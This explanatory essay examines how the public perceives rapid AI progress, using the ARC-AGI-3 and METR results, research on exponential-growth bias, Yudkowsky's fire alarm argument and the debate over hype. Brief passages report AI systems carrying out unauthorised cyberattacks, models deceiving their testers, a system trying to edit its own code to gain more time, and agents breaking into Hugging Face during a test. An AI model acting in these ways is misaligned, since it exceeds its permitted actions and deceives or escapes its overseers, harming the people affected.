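# How the public perceives fast AI progress, and how that affects when governments act

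## The steps from a new capability to a new rule

Public perception of AI progress is what people outside AI companies believe about how fast AI is improving and how that will affect them. These beliefs matter to policy because elected lawmakers seldom restrict a large industry unless they think voters want it. They matter more when the technology moves quickly, because if AI improves sharply within a few months, people may not notice in time for governments to act.

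A capability jump is a large improvement, within months, in what the best AI systems can do. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2026, their systems made large gains on at least two measures that outside organisations run.

### Two measures of speed

In March 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) made up of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The paper that introduced the benchmark reported that humans could solve every game while frontier systems scored below 1% (Chollet, 2026). The best of those systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with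 custom adapter*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later raised the record to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% in July (The Decoder). On 3 September, the foundation published a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

That last figure comes from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. The Standard one treats every company's model alike, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize also ran Astra through a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, and Astra scored 99.9%. Only the 62.7% is directly comparable with March's 0.50%. Newer scores on the Standard harness are higher, but they come from a single press account. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported 81.2% for Anthropic's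 Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in early December.

ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but declined to call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of ordinary life lacks. The foundation also noticed an almost binary pattern in how frontier models play. Once a model grasps a game's mechanics, it generally needs about as many moves as a person does. Scores on these games can therefore jump while the underlying skill grows more gradually.

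METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a longer series. It times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. In METR's January table (METR 2026), GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. METR cut recent values by up to a fifth in March. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or roughly a sevenfold increase each year.

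Measurements at the top of this scale are the least certain. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but on the page where it posts new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented that update on 20 November and described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The gains were uneven. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

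Two outside checks suggest that the pace of METR's time horizon trend is better established than any single value on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Neither the pace nor the values are strong evidence about work that a computer cannot check.

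### The chain

Several steps lead from a jump of this kind to a binding rule: the capability appears, evidence of it reaches people, they recognize the change, they interpret it, the issue becomes salient, a policy window opens, and lawmakers adopt the rule. This order is a simplification. Lawmakers sometimes act on expert advice that the public has never heard of, and an election can open a window before anyone has agreed on the problem. Separating the steps is useful mainly because any one of them can fail while the others succeed, and different failures need different remedies.

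*Capability* is what the best systems can do, whether or not outsiders have tested them. This step fails when the gain is smaller or narrower than it looks. People may then become alarmed, and lawmakers may pass a rule for a danger that does not yet exist. Naam argues something close to this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of real research tasks that its systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

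*Evidence that reaches people* includes test results, news reports, visible accidents and people's own use of the products. The public can miss a real gain because the company has not released the model, because it withholds the data, or because other news crowds out the story. All three happened at once in November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the acceleration were internal ones that Anthropic had not released, so nobody outside the company could try them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)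 recounts that the report came out on 5 November, in a week when the US midterm elections dominated the news, and that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so readers could not check the report's central claim.

*Recognition* means accepting that a capability jump has happened, whatever one thinks should be done about it, from no regulation to a ban. People can see the evidence and still not recognise a jump. Someone who reads that a model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzles learns very little from the number unless they also know that the best score six months earlier was 0.5%. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review noted that people often misread METR's original chart because its measures are complex.

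*Interpretation* is the meaning that people give to a change they have recognised. It depends heavily on the frame, which is the way an issue's cause, victims and remedy are presented. People interpreted Astra's results very differently. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people may one day look back on the model as the moment of AGI's creation, while the independent researchers in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributed its record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Politicians also disagree about how to respond to AI, though both Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump accept that it is advancing fast. Sanders wants the government to treat AI development as a national emergency, while Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their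 sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). For anyone who wants a rule, this step fails when the prevailing frame presents the advance as a reason to leave the industry alone.

*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things a person votes or acts on, as distinct from how worried they say they are. An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". This measures opinion about pace, not salience. A voter can hold that opinion firmly and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries, so a legislator who knows this sees little electoral risk in doing nothing.

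A *policy window* is a limited period in which a measure that was politically impossible can pass. Political scientists have several theories of what opens one, and a common element is the focusing event. This is a sudden, visible event, such as a deadly explosion at a chemical plant, that puts a problem before the public and lawmakers at the same moment. A warning shot is a focusing event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to prevent it, such as a leak that injures nobody but shows that every plant of the same design could explode. The unauthorised cyberattacks that AI systems carried out in 2026 may be warning shots.

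A policy window can fail to produce a rule in two ways. Whoever controls the legislative agenda may keep it closed even when the public cares a great deal, or it may open when nobody has a bill ready and close again while the drafters argue. AP's account of Congress in early December 2026 shows how the second could happen. Democrats were about to take control and several bills were circulating, but lawmakers had not settled which core ideas belonged in a law or whether federal limits should override state limits.

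*The rule* is a requirement that binds someone and that someone else can enforce. A legislature can act while the window is open and still produce a rule that covers last year's systems, or one that no agency has the staff to apply. The rule can also come too late. The response lag is the time from an event to a binding rule that addresses it, and METR's trend gives a rough sense of how much AI could change in that time. If time horizons double every 131 days, a rule that takes two years to arrive would apply to systems with horizons nearly fifty times as long as those that prompted it. No one can yet measure horizons that long, so the figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

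### Not noticing and explaining away

Two of these failures are easy to confuse because in both the public doesn't ask the government to act. Either nobody notices the change, or people acknowledge the reports or events but attribute them to a cause that would make a response unnecessary, such as marketing, a plot or party politics.

A smoke alarm can illustrate both. Suppose a fire starts in the kitchen at night, but the alarm has a flat battery, so no signal reaches the family and they sleep on. A new battery would have saved them. Now suppose the alarm works and everyone hears it, but someone says it must be the toaster again, and they all go back to bed. A louder alarm might only have strengthened their belief that it is oversensitive.

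The same holds for AI. Someone who tried a free chatbot in 2023, gave up on it and has not looked since needs a demonstration. But someone who has seen the demonstration and concluded that the company staged it to lift its share price will probably dismiss the next one for the same reason. Evidence about the cause, such as a test by an organisation with no stake in the result, could change that person's mind. This is one reason METR's independence matters so much to its critics, who point out, according to Mother Jones, that it relies on Anthropic's cooperation.

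Pollsters can easily confuse the two groups, because the uninformed and the unpersuaded will both answer "no" if a survey asks only whether AI poses a serious danger. Pollsters can tell the groups apart by asking separate questions about what AI systems can now do and why companies say what they say.

People are sometimes right to explain away a result. A reader who discounted Astra's 99.9% because the harness suited OpenAI's model had a fair point, and ARC Prize itself keeps the two scores separate when comparing companies. But it would be a mistake to dismiss the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% for the same reason, because the harness doesn't explain it.

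### Kinds of response

A government can respond in several ways, and the faster ones tend to be less binding. The times below are rough and apply to the United States in ordinary conditions. A severe shock can shorten most of them.

| Response | Usual time to make | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Days to weeks | The company, mostly through its reputation | The company |
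| Executive order | Days to months | Federal agencies, and private firms only where existing law gives the president that power | The next president, or a court |
| Agency rule | One to several years | Firms in the agency's field | A court, Congress, or the agency through a new rulemaking |
| Statute | Months to years | Everyone within its scope, usually with penalties | The legislature, or a court |
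| Treaty | Several years | States that ratify it | Any party that withdraws |

Pledges can have real effects. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six people from METR access to its offices and research teams on much the same terms as its own employees. No legislature could have arranged that as fast, but the access depends on company policy, and the company can end it. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 deals with internal and external auditors and leaves room for later regulation. But AP describes it as voluntary, and a president's signature does not turn a pledge into law, so the accord does not end the response lag.

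An executive order is the fastest step with legal force. The president can use one to direct agencies to study a risk, change what they buy or begin writing a rule. To impose new duties on a private developer, however, the president needs a power that Congress has already granted.

Agencies face the same limit. When a statute does give an agency authority over a subject, the agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments and answers the significant ones before issuing the final rule, which companies may challenge in court. The procedure is slow partly because it gathers technical objections that legislators would miss.

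Only a statute can create entirely new duties, fund an agency to enforce them and stay in force under a new president without anyone having to renew it. Proposals before Congress at the end of 2026 ranged from mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models to Sanders's bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. State legislatures can act sooner than Congress, and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that state laws were adding to the pressure on Congress.

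Unlike a national law, a treaty reaches developers in other countries, but it is the slowest of the five. Governments must first agree on a text, and in the United States two-thirds of the senators present must then consent to it. The treaty then usually binds companies only once each state has written its terms into domestic law.

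## Why people can miss a fast change

Even people who trust AI companies can be slow to recognise a jump in AI capabilities. They may misjudge how growth compounds, compare the present with the recent past, or judge the whole field by a product they tried long ago.

### Straight-line guesses

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that multiplies by a constant factor in each period, often by projecting it along a nearly straight line. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. After 24 months it has doubled six times and reached 64 hours. Someone who saw it rise from one hour to two in the first four months, and assumed it would keep gaining one hour every four months, would expect 7 hours. The two forecasts are close at first, at 4 hours and 3 hours after eight months. By the time the error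 is obvious, a government has lost much of the time it had to prepare.

In a classic 1975 experiment, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index that multiplied by about 2.7 each year, so its first five values were roughly 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked participants to estimate the tenth value intuitively. The correct answer is about 22,000, but nine in ten gave less than half of that.

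In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers fitted a simple formula to people's forecasts. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people continue it as if it were y = αe^(βbx), where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles at every step, a β of 0.2 means that people expect it to grow by about 15% per step. In the AI example, that would put the forecast for month 24 at 2.3 hours, which is lower even than the straight line, although β varied with the conditions of the experiment. Showing people more of the series did not help. Forecasts improved when the same two psychologists inverted the series so that it fell, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977). About a quarter of the participants who saw numbers then extrapolated correctly.

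*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists increasingly cited during the COVID-19 pandemic. This criticism is a reason not to rely on the exact value of β. But the case for the bias no longer depends on that experiment, because psychologists found the bias again in 2020 using a quantity that people had good reason to follow.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling every three days. In the first study, participants estimated the total number of cases on each of the past five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.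 Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. The news had reported the case numbers daily, so the bias affects how people see past growth as well as how they forecast it.

The other two studies tried to correct the mistake. In one, a random half of the participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and stating that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the true curve than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more. In the last study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Participants who first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one step. Since both groups had the same information, the difference came from working through its implications.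 Those who made the intermediate estimates also supported distancing and a lockdown more, and a statistical analysis linked this greater support to their higher estimates.

The effect on estimates has held up better than the effect on policy views. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the last study with 124 German politics students in November 2020, after months of news about exponential spread. Students who were given a hint to double the number every three days, and space to write down the intermediate steps, gave estimates 142% higher than the others. They approved more of limits on contact between households, but not significantly more of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or hybrid teaching. A sample this small could easily have missed a modest effect. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspected that 10 to 15% of the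 original American participants had clicked at random, which in this design pushes the estimates up.

The way growth is presented also affects how well people judge it. People judge growth better from a doubling time than from a daily growth rate, according to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, and knowing about the bias does not protect them from it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants extended 20 graphs each. They underestimated growth the most on an ordinary linear scale and came close to the right value on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line.

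These corrections would probably help less with AI. In March 2020 participants knew what a case was, agreed that more cases were worse, and could support a specific measure intended to reduce them. A longer time horizon on software tasks is harder to understand, and people who do understand it may welcome it. Exponential trends can also end. American cases stopped doubling every three days within weeks, and someone who expects less progress than METR's curve implies may turn out to be right because the trend slows, whether or not they can extrapolate it correctly.

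### A moving idea of normal

People also judge a change against what they are used to, which can itself change within a few years. The best measurement of this comes from a study of Twitter posts about the weather, *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 2.18 billion posts sent by users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990. People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and season. But if the county had gone through similar weeks in recent years, the increase was smaller, and after about five years of repetition it disappeared. People treated the weather of two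 to eight years earlier as normal, giving the most weight to the weather of two to four years earlier.

People stopped finding extreme temperatures surprising even though the temperatures still worsened their mood, as in the apocryphal story of the frog in slowly heating water. To check whether people had stopped remarking on the heat because they no longer minded it, perhaps after buying air conditioners, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and the effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure.

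If temperature rises by a fixed amount r each year and people compare it with a baseline that lags by an average of L years, the change they notice stays at r × L however long the warming continues. With warming of 0.05°C a year and a four-year lag, they notice a change of 0.2°C in both the first decade and the eighth. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of this century under a high-emissions scenario, 26% of years felt cooler than expected. They also concluded that if people pay attention to each unusual season only briefly, the opportunities to advance climate policy may be few and short.

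Whether this applies to AI depends on how fast AI changes compared with how fast people forget. Warming is slow, so a baseline from two years ago is nearly the same as the present. On METR's trend, AI systems improve so fast that anyone who compared today's with those of two years ago would notice the difference. The kind of habituation that Moore and colleagues measured would therefore hide a fast change in AI only if people's sense of normal adjusts within months. That is possible for a product someone uses every day, but the study's data do not measure it. Moore and colleagues also warn that people may get used to storms, floods and other acute events less readily than to changes in average temperature. The same may be true of accidents that AI systems cause.

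The form of the evidence can make a gradual change easier to see. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, showed 799 people the history of a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of its average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong. On a scale from 1 to 10, the lake group rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, and the temperature group rated it at 6.6. In a second experiment, 73% of those who saw the lake data believed that the pattern had shifted at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither graph contained a sudden shift, and Liu and colleagues call the impression an illusion. Presenting AI progress in the same way, by reporting that systems can now do a job they could not do last year,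 may also exaggerate how abrupt the progress was. The study did not measure what people wanted done about the change they saw.

### Judging by what one has used

People's exposure to AI systems varies widely. A person who asks a free chatbot for recipes and birthday messages may see little difference between the 2023 version and the current one, because the old one could already do both. METR's time horizons are based mostly on long software tasks, which this person never asks a chatbot to do. Some of the most capable systems are not for sale, and benchmark scores mean little to someone who does not follow them.

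This account is plausible, but the best-known comparison of experts and the public does not test it. *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, April 2025) reports separate surveys of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024, and a group of AI experts. As McClean (2025) reported the results, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. Both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short.

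Ten months later, public opinion had hardly changed. Pew asked 5,023 adults the same question again in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026), Pew's April 2026 round-up, still used these figures, which predate all of that year's gains in AI.

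Pew asked about people's hopes and fears about AI, not about what AI systems can do. An expert and a layperson could have the same understanding of current systems and still disagree about whether to welcome them. The public is also more worried than the experts, which doesn't fit a simple story in which experts worry while the public fails to notice.

A better test would be an experiment like those Lammers and colleagues ran. Researchers would show a random half of the participants what recent AI systems can do, or how quickly the length of the tasks they can complete has grown, and then compare the two groups' beliefs and policy views. None of the studies described above did this for AI, and their evidence that information changes people's minds comes from research on viruses and frozen lakes.

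### The fire alarm argument

People can also miss a fast change because they look to one another before they react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew on this in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that no unmistakable sign will tell everyone when to start working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. He was responding mainly to AI researchers who thought it was too early to start and expected such a sign.

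He starts with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did not report it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students with two actors who feigned indifference did so only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their unease, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that there is nothing to fear. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

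Yudkowsky then gives five reasons against waiting for an equivalent in AI.

1. *Distance does not justify delay.* If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start to prepare at once. He takes this example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.
2. *Big developments look far away until shortly before they arrive.* In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.
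3. *The best-informed people set the date.* A breakthrough happens when the leading project is ready, so what an average researcher knows is poor evidence about when that will be.
4. *Tools improve.* Work that exhausts today's engineers may be easy with the methods of five years later, so their sense of difficulty says little about timing.
5. *Confident forecasts often have no model behind them.* Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were sure AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them ventured an answer.

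He also argues that whenever a computer masters something impressive, people learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than they thought, and they can always argue about the proportions. He thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it mostly taught people about chess. He concludes that warning signs may well appear, but people will be able to dispute them until very near the end. Those who wait for certainty will "not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case", a line that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) repeated.

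The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's scores supports the claim about arguable evidence. The historical premise is weaker, because Yudkowsky picked cases in which the breakthrough came sooner than experts thought, and he concedes that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. His examples show that expert doubt is weak evidence that a breakthrough is far off, but not that one is near.

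Commenters on LessWrong, a web forum, found other gaps in the essay. To support his fifth reason, Yudkowsky had cited a survey in which AI researchers estimated that all occupations would be automated in 121 years, while colleagues asked a slightly different question, about all tasks, said 44. One commenter pointed out that the first group had just estimated when several individual occupations would be automated, which may have pushed their last answer later. Another observed that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to. If so, a group could choose a trigger in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practise reacting to it. A legislature does something similar when it writes a threshold into law before anyone has crossed it, though it must first agree that the threshold is worth having.

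Most Americans told AP-NORC's pollsters that AI was developing too fast, which counts against the social premise that people hide their unease about AI for fear of looking foolish. The strong version of that premise, in which nobody dares to express concern until the end, fails. A weaker version can survive because answers to a pollster are private, and pluralistic ignorance is a difference between what people think in private and what they show in company. "Too fast" is also a much weaker statement than "AGI is imminent", the belief Yudkowsky was writing about. The same respondent can complain about the pace and, if asked for a number, still guess 7 hours where the trend gives 64.

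When polls are published, legislators and voters learn that the worry is common, so embarrassment is less likely to keep them from acting. Whether they act then depends on how prominent the issue is in their minds.

### Alarms that come too early

People may also miss a fast change because someone raised the alarm too early. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and was widely ridiculed. The Lemoine effect is named after him. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines it as a pattern in which the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI first, and too early. Others correctly dismiss the alarm because the technology of the day does not justify it. When the technology later does, the issue is hard to raise again because everyone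 has learned that only cranks bring it up.

The page lists events that people once said would count as warnings: Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them, and a system from Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to gain more time. These systems were all too weak to be dangerous, and according to the page, the world did nothing. In its account, fiction had led people to expect a clear red line, but in reality a less clear one comes first, and companies and governments get used to crossing it.

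Lemoine's audience learned to distrust a type of claim. This differs from the habituation that Moore and colleagues measured, in which Twitter users grew used to something that was really happening to them. The remedy would also differ, because people who have learned to distrust a claim need to know what has changed since it was first made.

The Lemoine effect doesn't fit surveys of general public opinion well. Years of premature alarms should have made Americans calmer, but McClean found that their concern had grown since 2021, and about half were still mainly concerned in 2025. The effect may still apply to narrower claims, such as that a chatbot is conscious or is trying to escape, and to the engineers, journalists and officials who heard those claims first. The website gives examples of the effect but doesn't test it. A proper test would compare how people react to the same incident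 depending on whether they had heard an earlier false alarm about it.

### Two breakthroughs that people doubted

History offers cases in which the breakthrough had already happened and well-informed people still did not believe it.

Wilbur and Orville Wright made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The longest lasted 59 seconds. A newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, printed a largely invented account of a three-mile flight, and most others printed little or nothing. When the brothers invited reporters to a pasture outside Dayton, Ohio, in May 1904, the engine misbehaved and the machine barely left the ground, so the reporters lost interest. Over the next year and a half, the Wrights learned to turn, circle and stay up. On 5 October 1905, Wilbur flew about 24 miles in 39 minutes. By then, local people had watched many of the flights, and one visitor, the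 beekeeping supplier Amos Root, had published a description of what he saw in his own trade magazine.

Then the brothers stopped flying for more than two years because they feared that rivals would copy the design before the brothers had a patent and a buyer. They would not show the machine to customers who had not signed a contract. This secrecy made disbelief reasonable. In January 1906 *Scientific American* questioned the reported flights because American reporters would surely have uncovered them. The magazine changed its mind later that year after writing to witnesses, but many others did not, especially in France. The doubting editors relied partly on one another's silence, much as the students in the smoky room relied on one another's calm.

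Public flights ended the dispute in 1908, nearly five years after the first flight. On 8 August Wilbur took off from a racecourse near Le Mans, in front of French aviators who had openly called the brothers bluffers, and flew two circles in under two minutes. Several of the doubters apologised within days. In September Orville flew for more than an hour at Fort Myer, outside Washington. The eyewitness reports of 1905 had been accurate, but the sceptics were convinced by a repeatable performance that they could watch and were competent to judge.

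The Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had estimated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Chemists found fission products in the dust and could estimate when they had formed. A panel of senior scientists led by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in the Second World War, agreed that the cause was almost certainly a bomb.

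President Harry Truman was hard to persuade that the Soviets had a working bomb. In his public statement of 23 September 1949, he referred to an "atomic explosion" and avoided the word "bomb". The Soviets carried out two more tests in 1951, and the White House announced both. Yet in January 1953, days after leaving office, Truman told a reporter that he was still not convinced. Ordinary people could not check for themselves, whereas in 1957 radio amateurs could pick up the signal of the Sputnik satellite.

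The dust ended specialists' doubts within three weeks. Other people's doubts faded as the tests accumulated, and little was left to dispute after the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device in August 1953. No single event clearly settled the matter for Truman. He never fully believed in the 1949 Soviet test, but it was largely why he ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, four months after the announcement.

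## Explaining AI progress as hype or marketing

The public usually first hears about a new AI model from the company selling it, so even someone who follows the news closely and notices every announcement can conclude that most of it is advertising. Similarly, the French aviators who called the Wright brothers bluffers knew that the brothers had an aeroplane to sell, but wrongly doubted that they had flown.

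### The argument

A scholar writing for the Society for Social Studies of Science describes hype as a mix of promotion, exaggerated claims and collective excitement that can influence political agendas and investment.

1. AI companies profit when their systems seem powerful, because this attracts customers, investors and staff.
2. Outsiders often cannot check what the companies claim.
3. The companies have exaggerated before.
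4. People should therefore discount new claims, including warnings that a model is dangerous.

The premises are largely true, but the conclusion depends on what "discount" means. When a company makes a claim, Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds that the claim is true by how many times likelier the company is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the next model will be far ahead of the trend. If the company would boast either way, the announcement leaves the chance at 30%. If the company is twice as likely to boast when the model is far ahead, the chance rises to 46%. The chance would fall only if companies boasted more when they had less to show. A reader who ignores everything the companies say should therefore go back to what they already had reason to expect, which in AI is fast improvement.

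### Three theses

People who call AI progress hype may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

One version of the hype explanation is that the system cannot do what the company says, or does it only under favourable conditions. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna come closest to this view in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies, that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it, and that people who predict doom exaggerate the technology as much as those who sell it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, holds a narrower version. He accepts that language models are useful but doubts that making them larger will produce general intelligence.

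In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's capabilities are real but will spread slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades. A new method must first become a useful product, then people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt to it. Better models speed up only the start of this process.

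In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor support this with figures on use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "AI sceptics". They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast, so their thesis gives no reason to doubt that a jump in capabilities has happened.

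It does give a reason to worry less about one, and critics dispute that reason. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that AI may break with earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first. The thesis also fits some risks better than others. A hospital must retrain its staff before AI changes how it treats patients, but a criminal with access to a capable system can use it without waiting for others to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, yet OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Their answer to such dangers is resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb and respond to harms they did not foresee. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so someone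 can accept it and still want new rules.

*The capability is real but the warning serves the company.* A warning advertises the product's power, and it may also lead to rules that large firms can afford to follow and small ones cannot. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, described a related problem he called criti-hype, criticism that feeds on the hype it claims to oppose. Horning's *The postman always rings twice* explains the term as critics taking the extravagant claims of developers and executives at face value. For example, a columnist who reads that a chatbot will replace all lawyers and writes an alarmed essay about unemployed lawyers has repeated the sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to predictions of extinction.

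Criti-hype is a fault in how a critic reaches a conclusion, so it does not show that the conclusion is false. If a roofer warns that a roof leaks, the roofer stands to profit from the repair, and a neighbour who repeats the warning adds no evidence. The roof may still leak, so the owner has to check the attic.

### What a score can hide

Test scores can easily make a model look better than it is, even though they seem more objective than press releases. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that companies long used to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. These flaws do not all favour the companies, because faulty tests lower a model's score while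 training on the problems raises it.

The conditions of a test can matter as much as its questions, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. One such condition is the number of attempts. According to the appendix of Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI scored its models on one set of security exercises by whether they succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. A model that solves an exercise 20% of the time has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts. Either figure may be useful, since an attacker can often try again, but a newspaper that compares one company's 93% with another's 20% will report a difference between models that perform equally well.

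Even a fair benchmark score may be weak evidence of how well AI does ordinary work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work. This supports the slow-spread thesis, but it does not refute the measured gain.

### GPT-5, August 2025

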